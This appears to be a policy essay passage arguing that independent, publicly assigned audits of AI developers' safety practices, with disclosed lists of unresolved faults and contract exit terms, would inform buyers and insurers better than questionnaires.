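Audits could tell buyers more about an AI developer's safety practices than longer questionnaires could. If 5,000 firms each spend $10,000 questioning a developer, they spend $50m and probably get much the same prepared answers. One team of auditors with access to staff, logs and unreleased models could learn far more for a small fraction of that sum. Insurers, some of which now exclude AI claims, could also use the results.

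A one-page audit statement that the developer "complied in all material respects" would be easy for a non-technical executive to use, but it would have the same weakness as a SOC 2 report. A buyer would learn more from a list of the faults the auditors found, showing how serious each one was and whether the developer had fixed it. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get around a safeguard, but they could still publish the number and type of unresolved faults.

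The auditors' independence matters as much as their access. Evidence from factories suggests that auditors will report fewer problems if developers choose and pay them. Illinois or the federal government could assign auditors, collect the fees in a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests, as in Gujarat. That would be harder with AI, because few people have the skills to audit the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to.

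An audit that checks only whether a developer follows its own rules can pass a developer with weak rules. Buyers would need to know both whether the developer followed its rules and whether those rules make the model safe enough for the intended use. A bank, for example, would still have to test its loan tool on its own files.

Buyers also have to act on what auditors report. A contract could require the developer to send customers the auditors' list of unresolved faults each year, and let them leave without penalty if a serious fault remains after 90 days. An executive could enforce that term by checking the list against the deadline, without understanding how the model works. A small firm is unlikely to get this term alone, but a large customer or a group of buyers might. A developer that had already agreed to audits would find it awkward to withhold the results from customers.
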